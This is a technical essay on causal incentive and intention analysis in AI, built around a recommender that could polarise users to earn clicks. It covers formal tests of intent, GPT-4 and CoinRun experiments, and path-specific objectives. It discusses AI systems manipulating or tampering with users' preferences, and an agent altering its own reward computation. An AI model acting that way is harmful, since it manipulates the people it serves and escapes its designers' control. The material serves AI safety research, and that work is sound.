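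For a switch from the provocative post to the neutral one, the natural indirect effect through opinion is 0.75 − 1.10 = −0.35. The effect is called "natural" because each person is assigned the opinion they would have had after the neutral post. Someone who would become polarised after either post therefore stays polarised, whereas a cruder comparison might assign everyone the same opinion. The direct effect of the switch, with opinions kept as they would be after the provocative post, is 1.30 − 1.10 = 0.20. The two effects add up to −0.15, the actual difference between the posts. The sum is exact because opinion has no influence on immediate clicks in this example. If polarised users also reacted differently to the post itself, there could be a remainder.

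### Reading the incentive from the graph

The calculation above used numbers that a platform may not have, but Everitt and colleagues prove that such numbers are sometimes unnecessary. They say that a graph *admits* an incentive on a variable if at least one choice of functions and probabilities would produce the incentive. Their theorem is that a graph with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on *X* if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through *X* to a utility node. *X* may also be the utility node at the end of the path.

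To prove the "only if" half, suppose that no such path exists. Then either the decision has no directed path to *X*, or *X* has none to any utility node. If the decision can't reach *X*, then *X* has the same value whatever the agent does, so setting it to its value under another decision changes nothing. If *X* can't reach a utility node, then changing *X* doesn't affect utility. In both cases, utility stays the same for each setting of the background variables, so expected utility does too. This holds whatever numbers we put into the graph.

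A single example with an incentive is enough to prove the "if" half. Take any path from the decision through *X* to a utility node. Let the decision be 0 or 1, let each later variable on the path copy the one before it, and set every variable off the path to 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1, which gives a utility of 1. If *X* instead had the value it would have had under the decision 0, the rest of the path would copy that 0 and utility would be 0. The two sides of the formula differ, so there is an incentive on *X*.

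In the recommender's graph, arrows lead from posts to influenced opinions and from there to clicks, so influenced opinions meet the condition. Clicks also meet it, since they are the utility. Original opinions and the system's model of them don't meet it, because no arrow leads from posts to either.

| | Can have value of control | Can have an instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | Yes | No |
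| Model of original opinions | Yes | No |
| Influenced opinions | Yes | Yes |
| Clicks | Yes | Yes |

The designers want the system to have an incentive to influence clicks, and object only to its incentive to influence users' opinions. The theorem doesn't determine which incentives are bad, so the designers have to judge that themselves.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, make this separation for a recommender that acts over many time steps. In their graph, the system observes a state that records how users responded to its recent recommendations, and its reward depends on how that state changes. They count a path from a recommendation to the reward as safe if it runs only through these recorded states. The paths they worry about run through the user's underlying interests, which the system doesn't observe.

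They also show how easy it is to leave those interests out. Two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system has the same record for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. A graph that contains only recommendations, records and rewards can't represent this difference. The theorem covers only the variables in the graph, so without a node for the user's interests, it can't identify an incentive to change them. Finding no such incentive in this graph is therefore very weak evidence that the system has none.

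Some of the arrows are easy to get right because, as Everitt and colleagues remark, many causal relationships follow directly from how people design an agent and its objective. An engineer who writes a reward that counts clicks knows that clicks lead to reward. Other arrows depend on facts about people that the engineer has to find out or assume, such as whether a week of angry posts changes what someone thinks about immigration, and whether that change affects what they click on.

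### From the graph to the numbers

A graph can rule out an incentive, but a graph that admits one shows only that the incentive is possible. If polarised users later clicked at the same rate as everybody else, 0.4, changing their opinions wouldn't change total clicks. The recommender would then have no incentive to influence opinion, even though the graph would still have an arrow from opinion to clicks.

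Effects on different people can also cancel out. Suppose that three of the ten users become polarised only after the provocative post and three others only after the neutral one, while one is always polarised and three never are. Either post then leaves four people polarised, and later clicks are 0.60 in both cases. Swapping the opinions produced by one post for those produced by the other doesn't change the expected total, so by the definition there is no incentive on opinion, even though the choice of post determines what six of the ten people end up thinking. If the recommender could tell the two groups apart, each group would be a separate decision context, and the recommender would have an incentive on opinion in both. More data about users can therefore create an incentive even if the reward and the users stay the same.

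The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. If polarised users clicked at a rate of 0.41 instead of 0.9, swaying the seven persuadable users would add only 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007 clicks. The graph would look the same as when swaying them added 0.35. Everitt and colleagues accept that their results don't help to compare the strength of different incentives. We can calculate the difference if we have numbers, but the case with three persuadable users showed that even this doesn't tell us what the system will do.

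### Side effects and substitutes

An instrumental control incentive covers only changes that affect the agent's utility. Suppose a recommender's reward counts only immediate clicks, and a provocative post gets 0.6 clicks while a neutral one gets 0.5. The recommender shows the provocative post and polarises seven people who would otherwise have kept their opinions. Since their opinions never affect its reward, it has no instrumental control incentive over them, even though it changes them and leaves the users polarised. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) includes a diagram with this structure, in which the part of the environment that needs protection does not influence reward, so the agent has no such incentive to control it. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) introduces a separate concept, the impact incentive, which covers an agent's influence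 on a variable whether it helps the agent or is merely a side effect.

However, the definition includes some effects that would be side effects under the bombers' test. If later clicks also count, the recommender whose provocative post gets 0.6 immediate clicks has an incentive to influence opinion, even though it would have shown the post anyway. Intention is a stronger condition because the effect on opinion must change which post the system chooses.

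Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive to influence one variable means little in practice if an incentive to influence another would lead to the same decisions. A designer might remove the incentive to influence political opinion but leave one to influence how angry users feel when they open the app. If the posts that make people angry also make them more extreme, the system may go on showing the same posts, which is another case of the problem of closeness.

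### Optimal policies and trained systems

The definition refers to optimal policies, and a trained recommender may never have learned to act on its incentive. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore distinguish between user tampering that is *learnable* and tampering that a system has learned to *exploit*. Tampering is learnable if the system can influence the user's interests and would get more reward by doing so. A system exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. Finding out whether a system does this requires examining the trained system as well as its incentives.

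This is less of a weakness than it may seem. An engineer can draw the graph before training anything and use it to compare designs without waiting to see how each system affects its users. Better training should also bring a system's behaviour closer to the optimal policy, so an incentive that is harmless in a weak recommender may become harmful after an upgrade.

### One decision at a time

The theorem applies to graphs with one decision, but a feed involves thousands. If there is only one agent, one can treat the whole policy as a single decision made before the first post, but then one can't tell which recommendation an incentive belongs to. Alternatively, one can analyze a single recommendation and assume that a fixed policy makes all the later ones.

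*MONA* (2025), which presents a method for training systems to optimise only one step ahead, applies the theorem to individual actions. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, each action comes with an incentive to influence the next state, every state after that, and all later rewards. Under the one-step method, the incentive covers only the next state and the reward and approval for that step. A recommender trained this way would have no incentive to influence what a user will think next month.

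The assumption that everything else stays fixed is harder to justify when several parts of a system learn from one another. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an actor-critic system, in which the actor chooses actions to get good scores from the critic, and the critic learns to predict the actual reward. The actor's choice affects its score directly, not through the state of the world, so by the theorem, the actor has no incentive to control that state. Yet it behaves as if it were trying to control the state, because the critic has learned which actions lead to states with high rewards.

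Something similar could happen in a feed where one model chooses posts and another scores them by the watch time they are likely to bring over the next month. Considered alone, the choosing model has no incentive to influence users' opinions, since its utility is the score. But if polarised users watch more, the scoring model will learn to give polarising posts higher scores, and the choosing model will select them. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the single-decision test is reliable only if nothing else in the system adapts to the hypothetical change. A scoring model that retrains on new data every night would not meet that condition.

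## Formal tests of what a system intends

A recommender can have an incentive to influence opinion without intending to polarise anyone. When the provocative post could sway only three of the ten users, the recommender had this incentive but still showed the neutral post. A test of intent has to start from the action the system chose and identify which effects made that action the better choice. One line of formal work on this question began with trolley problems.

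### Trolleys

In the best-known trolley problem, a trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can throw a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one man instead. In a variant, the side track loops back to the main line, so the five survive only if the trolley hits the man on the loop and stops. People find throwing the switch less acceptable in the loop case. *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) explains such judgements with a model of what the person at the switch intends.

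They draw the decision as an influence diagram, find the policy with the highest expected utility, and take the best outcome that the agent can foresee from following it. In the side-track case, this outcome includes five survivors and one dead man. The agent's intention is a smallest set of nodes in that outcome whose removal would change the optimal policy. The agent would still throw the switch if the nodes for the man on the side track were removed, so his death is a side effect. It would have no reason to throw the switch without the nodes for the five, so it intends to save them. In the loop case, the agent intends the trolley to hit the man, because hitting him stops it, but does not intend his death, since a trolley that hit him without killing him would stop too. This verdict is open to the same objection as the terror bomber's excuse.

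Observers can also infer different intentions from the same action. If someone diverts a trolley away from one stranger and towards two others, observers infer that the agent meant to kill the two. If the one person is the agent's brother, they infer that the agent gives priority to family. An observer therefore has to know or guess what an agent wants before inferring its intentions from its behaviour. This is easier with recommenders than with people because engineers write down the reward, although a trained system may have learned to pursue something slightly different.

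### Affecting a variable and bringing about an outcome

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, move the idea into structural causal models, and hold outcomes fixed instead of removing them. They assume an agent that maximises expected utility, given its own probabilities for how the world works. Suppose it chooses the action *a*. It *intends to affect* a set of variables *O* if there is a set *O*′, containing *O*, for which

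E[*u*(*a*)] ≤ max<sub>*a*′ ∈ REF(*a*)</sub> E[*u*(*a*′, with *O*′ = *O*′<sub>*a*</sub>)]

and no smaller set inside *O*′ satisfies the inequality. Here *u* is utility and REF(*a*) is a reference set of other actions the agent could have taken. The right-hand side is the most the agent could expect from one of those actions if the variables in *O*′ still had the values that *a* would have given them. If this is at least as much as *a* itself is worth, the agent has no further reason to do *a*.

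The larger set *O*′ is needed when an agent has more than one reason to act. Suppose Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. If he wants only Rufus dead, he would plant it whatever happened to Sibella, and her death is a side effect. But suppose he gains 50 units of utility from each death. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and if Sibella were going to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. Testing each death separately would therefore suggest that he intends neither. If both were going to die anyway, he would have no reason to plant the bomb, so the smallest set contains both deaths.

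The choice of reference set can change what an agent is judged to intend. Daniel, a philanthropist, can fund a programme that supports five schools and four clinics, one that supports two schools and five clinics, or nothing. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and running either programme costs 1. He picks the first programme, which is worth 8. If five schools were guaranteed, the second programme would be worth 9 and he would switch to it, so comparing the two programmes suggests he intends to affect only the schools. If the first programme is instead compared with doing nothing, he would choose to do nothing only if both the schools and the clinics were guaranteed, so he intends to affect both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner prefer this second answer. They suggest that the reference set should often consist of a default action, such as doing nothing, and that it may also include whatever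 society regards as the moral choice.

An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending the value that results. Suppose a surgeon removes part of a cancer patient's lung, knowing that the operation may be fatal, and the patient dies. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death. An agent therefore *intends to bring about* a particular value *o* of a variable *O* only if it intends to affect *O*, it believes that its action may lead to *o*, and no other value of *O* that it thinks could follow from the action has a higher expected utility. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that "hopes" is often a better word than "intends" for unlikely outcomes, such as winning five million dollars with a lottery ticket.

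### Guaranteeing the outcome another way

Ward and colleagues extend the idea of intending to affect a variable to particular outcomes. An agent intended to cause an outcome if some alternative to its chosen action would have been just as good for it, had that alternative been certain to produce the outcome too. For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car, which is inside. He intended to get the money, because he would no longer want the fire if he were sure to be paid without it. He would still want the fire if the car were sure to be destroyed without it, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

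The test covers means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get beans, run the espresso machine and avoid being switched off, because it needs to do all three and would skip any step that was certain to happen without it.

This first version fails when no single reason is enough. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and pay less tax, and she would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits. Ward and colleagues therefore follow the 2018 definition and let an intended outcome be part of a larger set, as long as every outcome in the set is needed. This condition excludes the charity's newsletter, which Alice also receives but doesn't care about.

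Another refinement excludes outcomes that an agent wanted but that happened by luck. A spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield, but some signals never arrive. If a submarine that received no signal enters the minefield by chance, the spy wanted this to happen but did not intentionally cause it. The refinement therefore ties an agent's intentions to *settings*, where a setting is a complete assignment of values to the background variables. In the ten-user example, each user is a setting.

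The full definition compares the agent's policy π with an alternative π′ from a reference set:

E<sub>π</sub>[*U*] ≤ E<sub>π′</sub>[*U*<sub>*Y*<sub>π|*W*</sub></sub>]

The left-hand side is the total utility the agent expects from π. On the right, the agent follows π′, but each variable in *Y* takes the value π would have given it in the settings that *W* lists for that variable. In all other settings, it takes the value π′ gives it. The agent intentionally causes the outcome of a variable *O* in a setting *e* if *O* belongs to *Y*, *W* lists *e* for *O*, the inequality holds for some π′ in the reference set, and dropping any variable from *Y* or any setting from *W* would break the inequality.

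### The sleeping viewer

Ward and colleagues illustrate the definition with a recommender that can show comedy, drama or addictive content. Each user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and the system can observe which. Users watch anything that matches their taste and anything addictive. The system scores 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise, so it does equally well by matching each user's taste or by showing everyone addictive content.

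If the system shows addictive content, it intends to make people watch, because any other policy would do just as well if people were certain to watch anyway. The test has to compare the system's policy with one that does worse, such as showing everyone comedies. A policy of matching tastes already earns 1, so guaranteeing that people watch would not improve it, and none of the effects in the model explains why the system chose addictive content over content people like.

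Suppose users sometimes fall asleep with the app running. This gives the system its highest possible reward, but nothing it shows affects whether they fall asleep. Under the 2018 definition, the system intends users to watch only in the cases where they are asleep, since that is the best outcome it considers possible. Ward and colleagues object that this is backwards, because the system's choice makes no difference to sleeping users and is made to get the others to watch. Their own definition excludes settings with a sleeping user, because guaranteeing that the app keeps playing in those settings adds nothing to the value of any alternative.

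The objection is good, although Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had partly anticipated it. They suggested that where results are uncertain, one might count all reasonably good outcomes as intended, not only the best. That would include the viewers who are awake again, but it would still include the sleeping ones.

Ward and colleagues call this system a manipulative recommender, adapting it from Kasirzadeh and Evans's work on user tampering. But in the adapted version, a background variable determines each user's taste, and no arrow runs from the content to that variable. The system can therefore intend to make people watch but not to change what they prefer.

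### The ten users again

In the ten-user example, the post does affect opinion. The recommender chose the provocative post, worth 1.10, over the neutral post, worth 0.95. If users already held the opinions that the provocative post produces, the neutral post would earn 1.30, and the recommender would have no reason to show the provocative one. Changing opinions was therefore one of its reasons for choosing the provocative post.

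To find out whose opinions the recommender system intends to change, we guarantee the change for a few users at a time. Each persuadable user who is certain to become polarised adds 0.05 to the neutral post's total.

| Persuadable users certain to become polarised | Neutral post's total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.10 |
| 7 | 1.30 |

If three such users are guaranteed to become polarised, the neutral post does as well as the polarising one. Any three of the seven are enough, and no two are, so each of the seven belongs to some smallest set, and the recommender intentionally polarises all of them. It does not intentionally polarise the user who becomes polarised whatever it shows, because guaranteeing that person's opinion adds nothing to the neutral post's value, so the minimality condition excludes them. The two users who never become polarised are excluded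 for the same reason.

The recommender intends to polarise particular people even though it can't tell the ten apart. In the same way, a burglar who tries every door in a street intends to get into whichever house is unlocked, without knowing which one that is.

The guarantee could also be real. If a rival app were going to polarise the same seven people, a recommender that knew this would switch to the neutral post and receive 1.30.

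### Verdicts that depend on the model

The verdict is less stable in the variant where the provocative post brings 0.6 immediate clicks and a total of 1.40. Polarisation is then a side effect by the bombers' test, and the formal definition gives the same result as long as the graph has a single node for all clicks. Guaranteeing the opinions raises the neutral post's total only to 1.30, still below 1.40. Guaranteeing total clicks is enough by itself, so guaranteeing the opinions as well is unnecessary.

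The result changes if we split that node into immediate clicks and later clicks. Guaranteeing 0.6 immediate clicks raises the neutral post's value from 0.95 to 1.05, and guaranteeing the opinions as well raises it to 1.40. Only the two guarantees together are enough, so both variables belong to the smallest set. Under this test, the recommender now intends to polarise all seven people, although only the way we record its clicks has changed.

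Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe the same kind of problem with a student who studies for an exam. She values good grades and the job they will bring. Either would be reason enough to study. Under their definition, she intends only to get good grades, because holding the grades fixed also fixes the job. If one adds a variable for the sense of accomplishment that comes with the grades, and holds that fixed instead of the grades, she also intends to get the job. They accept that intention depends on the model and that people may disagree about which model is right.

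In the 0.6 variant, the split graph seems better. The recommender gains from both polarising people and the immediate clicks, much as Louis gains from both deaths, so a full account of its reasons should include both. The bombers' test checks only whether the effect on opinion was decisive. In the original example, where the provocative post brings 0.3 immediate clicks, both tests give the same answer on both graphs.

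The problem of closeness also recurs in the choice of variables for the graph. In the trolley loop case, the agent intends to kill the man if a single variable represents both hitting and killing him, but not if each has its own variable. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable is appropriate if the person at the switch can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. For a recommender, suppose that a provocative post creates a habit of checking the phone, and that the habit leads to both more clicks and more extreme opinions. The change in opinion would then be a by-product of the means, like the death on the loop when it has its own variable. If the extreme opinions themselves produce the clicks, changing the user's opinions is the means.

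The test's result also depends on which alternatives are in the reference set. Suppose the only alternative is another post that polarises the same seven people but gets 0.2 immediate clicks. The provocative post is then better only because of its immediate clicks, so by this test the recommender does not intend to polarise anyone. A company that wanted this result could compare its feed only with equally divisive ones. To prevent this, the reference set should include at least one policy that does not change users' opinions.

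### What follows from intending an outcome

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. They use Halpern's definition of an actual cause, which is designed to handle cases where something else would have caused the outcome anyway. For example, Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock, and Billy would have thrown his own rock if she hadn't. The bottle would have broken even without her throw, but her throw still counts as a cause because the bottle would not have broken if she hadn't thrown and Billy had also not thrown, as he actually didn't.

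The proof needs only the simple case without a backup. If the alternative policy would have produced the same outcome in some setting, guaranteeing the outcome there changes nothing, so that setting is superfluous and is excluded by the minimality condition. In every remaining setting, the outcome depends on the agent's choice, so an agent never intentionally causes something it believes it cannot affect.

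Whether an agent intends an outcome depends on the agent's own model. For example, a man sets out to murder his uncle, but he is so nervous that he loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He did not intentionally kill his uncle by running him over, because in his own model the pedestrian was a stranger.

Two other theorems relate an agent's intentions to the graph. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome of a variable only if the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on that variable. For any graph that admits this incentive, some choice of functions and probabilities produces the intention. A designer who removes every path from posts through opinion to reward therefore rules out both the incentive to influence opinion and the intention to do so.

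When the path exists, though, incentive and intention can differ. The case with three persuadable users had an incentive without an intention, and the reverse can also happen. Take the earlier case in which each post polarises three users whom the other does not, so the effects cancel out and there is no incentive on opinion. Suppose the provocative post gets 0.55 immediate clicks and the neutral post gets 0.50, for totals of 1.15 and 1.10. The recommender prefers the provocative post purely for its immediate clicks. But the full definition of intention lets us guarantee outcomes for selected users. If we guarantee that just one of the three people swayed by the provocative post ends up polarised, the neutral post also reaches 1.15, so the recommender counts as intentionally polarising that person.

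This looks like a mistake in the definition. Polarising that person brings in clicks, but the recommender loses just as many by not polarising someone else, and the definition allows us to count the gain and ignore the loss. Under the 2018 definition, which fixes the variable for everyone at once, the recommender does not intend to affect opinion here.

### Inferring intention from behaviour

Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural definition, which, unlike the tests so far, doesn't require knowing the system's utility or its model of the world. They treat the system as a *policy oracle*, which takes a description of a change to the world and returns the policy the system would then adopt. The system behaviourally intends an outcome if fixing that outcome, and again nothing superfluous, makes it adopt a different policy.

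They prove that this agrees with the subjective definition under two conditions. The system must be robustly optimal, meaning that its policy maximises expected utility after every possible intervention. It must also depart from the alternative policy only for a strict gain. For one direction of the proof, suppose that fixing some outcomes led the system to change its policy even though the old policy was still strictly better. The system would then have moved to a worse policy, which a robustly optimal system never does. The strict-gain condition settles ties, such as the one at 1.10 when exactly three persuadable users are certain to become polarised.

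Their demonstrations use systems that are now several years old. One involves an agent that earlier researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs from left to right and collects a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was instead directly in front of it, the agent still carried on to the end. Ward and colleagues conclude that it had not intended to get the coin. Strictly, they showed only that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself, since they could not check every set of outcomes that included it. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end of the level when the coin was in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin.

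They also tested GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. When a user wrote that they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call the emergency services and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, it had intended the user to get medical help. In another test, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but continued if the user had mentioned an apple. When it was also told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the user towards "monkey" first.

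The last case is harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, into English. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues see two possible explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. If so, it was like the man who ran over his uncle. Or it may have recognised them all along and given more weight to avoiding harm once the word appeared, in which case the teaching may have been intentional.

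Either way, the added sentence fixed an outcome and also gave GPT-4 new information, but the definition requires an intervention that only fixes the outcome. The ambulance message may have the same defect, because someone who has already called an ambulance has shown that they are taking the symptoms seriously.

### Systems that do not adapt

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang et al., 2024) turned the behavioural definition into multiple-choice tests. In a typical question, the model must choose what to do about a headache. The model counts as intending a helpful outcome if it picks a helpful answer, such as a painkiller, and switches to a different helpful answer when told that the user has already taken one. The smallest models scored lowest, and models fine-tuned for chat scored higher than those that weren't. GPT-4, two Claude models and the largest Llama and Mistral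 models had near-perfect scores.

Ward, Yang and colleagues connect small models' low scores with weaker reasoning and adaptation, so a small model may fail the test without being any less inclined to help. The theorem does not cover such models, because it holds only for systems that always adapt in the best way.

A further test shows that a low score for unethical intentions can be falsely reassuring. In one item, a user wants a better job, and the only suitable one belongs to their superior. The model can advise the user to talk about their ambitions or to spread rumours about the superior. Under the test, the model intends the unethical means if it recommends the rumours but chooses differently when other jobs are available. A Llama chat model with 13 billion parameters had the lowest score for unethical intentions, but it and a smaller Llama chat model typically chose the unethical option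 in both versions. A model that recommends spreading rumours whether or not they are useful counts as having no intention to spread them. Similarly, a recommender that always showed provocative posts, whatever its users already thought, would count as having no intention to polarise them.

### Does the system have a causal model?

A system can intend something in the subjective sense only if it has a causal model of its world. To support the claim that capable systems have one, Ward and colleagues rely on a theorem from Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). The theorem concerns an agent that makes the best choice after every one of a large class of changes to its environment. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision problems of a certain type, one could reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that influences the agent's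 utility from its policies. The reconstruction works by varying the mixture of changes until the agent's best choice flips, then calculating the probabilities from the points where it flips. If the agent falls slightly short of the best choice, the reconstruction has an error that grows in proportion to the shortfall.

They give the example of a doctor who moves to a new ward, where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To keep making good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know a good deal about how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

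The theorem has a serious gap for recommenders that change opinions, because it covers only *unmediated* tasks, in which the agent's decision does not affect its utility through the environment. Classifying a photograph is unmediated because the label doesn't change the picture. A recommender that earns later clicks by changing opinions is excluded because the posts it shows affect those clicks through users' opinions. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper whose title describes this extension, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

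Even with the gap closed, the agent would have to cope with changes to every variable in its environment for the theorem to apply. A feed trained on one platform's users under one set of conditions may do very well there without being robust in this sense. The theorem also shows only that the policies contain enough information to recover a causal model, not that the system uses such a model when it picks a post.

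The difficulty is clearest in model-free systems, which build no such model. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies to them a legal account by the philosopher Antony Duff, in which an agent intends a result if it wants the result, believes that its action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. A system rewarded directly for a result arguably wants it, and training makes the actions that produce it more likely. The paper acknowledges that this may stretch the notion of belief too far. The argument also doesn't show that a recommender intends to change its users' opinions. A recommender rewarded for clicks might want clicks in this sense, but it isn't rewarded directly for changing opinions.

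### Newer ways of measuring goals

Research in 2025 and 2026 has mostly measured how strongly a system's behaviour serves a goal, which is a broader property than intention. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate this property from ability by measuring how fully a model uses its capabilities towards a goal it has been given. That would help show whether the small models that failed the headache test were unable to adapt their answers or were able to but didn't.

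*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, proposes an *intention quotient*, which measures where the agent's chance of reaching a given state falls between the lowest and highest chances that any available behaviour would give. In the ten-user example, a user ends up polarised with probability 0.8 after the provocative post and 0.1 after the neutral one, so a recommender that shows the provocative post gets the top score. The quotient alone cannot distinguish an aim from a side effect, because the recommender would get the same score if polarised users clicked no more than anyone else and the provocative post were simply more popular.

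More worryingly, behaviour may also mislead because a system with the wrong goals could behave well when doing so happens to serve those goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises this problem and proposes combining behavioural tests with probes of the system's internal representations. For a recommender, one could look for an internal variable that tracks the user's opinion and check whether changing it alters the choice of post. If it does, that would be good evidence that the system takes opinion into account, though it may do so only to serve users as they are, without aiming to change them.

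*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adapts Ward and colleagues' definition to the design of a system. On this reading, an outcome is intentional if the algorithm was structured as it is in order to cause it. Intention in this sense is easier to investigate, because engineers leave documents and can answer questions, but the definition would miss an intention that arose only in training.

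The behavioural definition is hard to apply to a live feed, because nobody can guarantee what a real person will think. The nearest substitute is to see what the system shows to people who are already polarised. In the ten-user example, a recommender that could identify such a user would choose the neutral post, which gets 1.40 clicks instead of 1.20. This would be evidence that it shows other users the provocative post in order to change their opinions. But real users who are already polarised may well enjoy provocative posts more than other people do. The recommender would then keep showing them these posts, and the test would miss any intention to change other users' opinions. A simulation avoids this problem by holding opinions fixed, and changing nothing else, while the system retrains, but the reliability of its result depends on how realistic the simulated users are.

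## Path-specific objectives: definition and calculation

Holding users' opinions fixed in a simulation can reveal whether a recommender picks provocative posts in order to change those opinions. The same method can be used to train a recommender that has no incentive to change them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, by Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, proposes scoring each action as if the user's opinions developed as they would under some default behaviour. A post's effect on the user's opinions then doesn't affect its score.

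### Delicate states

The method starts by dividing the environment into two parts. Farquhar and colleagues call a state *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and if deliberate action can easily harm it. Their example is a person's political beliefs. They call the rest *robust*. A recommender's designers may know exactly what the bandwidth for its videos costs, so they can safely put bandwidth in the reward, but they would find it much harder to specify which political beliefs the system should encourage.

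A state may be hard to reward for any of five reasons:

- *There is no ranking.* People's political views may have no ethical order from worst to best, or it may be wrong to write such an order into software.
- *The ranking is vague.* Some preferences may really be better than others, but we may not trust engineers to say which.
- *Nobody can enforce the reward.* If the state is the part of the machine that computes the reward, an agent that alters it may also remove the penalty for altering it.
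- *The reward is illegal.* If the state is the market price of an asset, paying an agent to move it may amount to market manipulation.
- *The designers have divided the work.* Judges apply the law as it stands and leave its political consequences to others. Similarly, if one agent relies on a measure of another agent's performance, the designers may want to keep that measure out of the second agent's reward.

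The first two apply most clearly to users' preferences. Leaving preferences out of the reward doesn't help, because a recommender rewarded only for clicks can still get more clicks by changing users' preferences.

A designer could reward the system for giving users the right opinions, but would again have to say which opinions are right. The designer could instead penalise the system whenever a user's preferences change, but this gives it an incentive to control those preferences to keep them as they were. If a user is becoming a vegetarian because of her friends, for example, the system has a reason to show her steak recipes. Farquhar and colleagues want a system that gets no reward for influencing people, which is different from one that tries to avoid influencing them. Whether this is enough to protect users depends on what they call the stability of the delicate state, meaning how hard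 it is to harm that state through actions with other aims.

The system also loses its reward for changes that users would welcome. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) applies the method to small games in which one agent can deceive another. It cuts the path from the first agent's decision to the second's, and notes that the first agent then can't learn to influence the second in any way, "including positively". Similarly, a music service could still earn reward from clicks by finding out that a listener already likes jazz, but it would earn none for teaching someone to like it.

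### Effects along chosen paths

The mathematics comes from the paper in which Pearl defined natural indirect effects. One of his examples is a drug that gives patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may change how well the drug works. The manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still be effective if it no longer caused headaches. To find out, the manufacturer needs to switch off the path from the drug to headaches and leave every other cause of headaches in place. Assuming that nobody has a headache would give the wrong answer, because some patients get headaches for other reasons and would still take aspirin.

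Switching off the path from posts to opinions works the same way. Friends, newspapers and other apps still influence what the user thinks, and only the posts' influence disappears.

To define such an effect in general, one chooses a reference value *x*∗ for the cause and a set of arrows *g* along which the effect may travel. One then divides the inputs of each structural function into two groups. Inputs that arrive by an arrow in *g* behave normally. Any other input takes the value it would have had under *x*∗, so that the function becomes

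*f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*pa*<sub>*i*</sub>(*g*), *pa*<sub>*i*</sub>∗, *u*)

where *pa*<sub>*i*</sub>(*g*) are the inputs inside *g*, *pa*<sub>*i*</sub>∗ are the reference values of the inputs outside it, and *u* is the setting of the background variables. The path-specific effect of *x* is the value of the outcome under *x* in this modified model, minus its value under *x*∗.

Pearl demonstrates the construction on a graph with four variables, relabeled here for a recommender. A post affects the user's mood and opinion, mood affects opinion and clicks, and opinion affects clicks. Suppose we want only the effect that runs from the post to mood, then to opinion, then to clicks. We first calculate the mood that the new post produces, then the opinion that results from that mood and the *old* post, and finally the clicks that result from that opinion and the *old* mood. Holding mood or opinion constant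 would not isolate this effect, because both must change to transmit it.

The path-specific effect is easier to calculate in the simple recommender graph, which contains only posts, opinion and clicks. If only the direct path from posts to clicks is permitted, the effect is what Pearl calls the natural direct effect.

### The objective

A path-specific objective makes an effect of this kind the thing that the agent maximises. Farquhar and colleagues define it for one action at a time, and the designer has to supply three things:

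- *G*′, a copy of the causal graph without the arrows that the effect may not use;
- π, the policy by which the agent expects to make its later decisions;
- *ā*, a default action to compare with.

The objective for an action *a* is then the path-specific effect of *a* on total utility *U*, relative to *ā*, along the arrows that remain:

SE<sub>*G*′</sub>(*a*, *ā*; *U*, ε)

where ε is the setting of the background variables. In practice, the agent maximises the average over all such settings.

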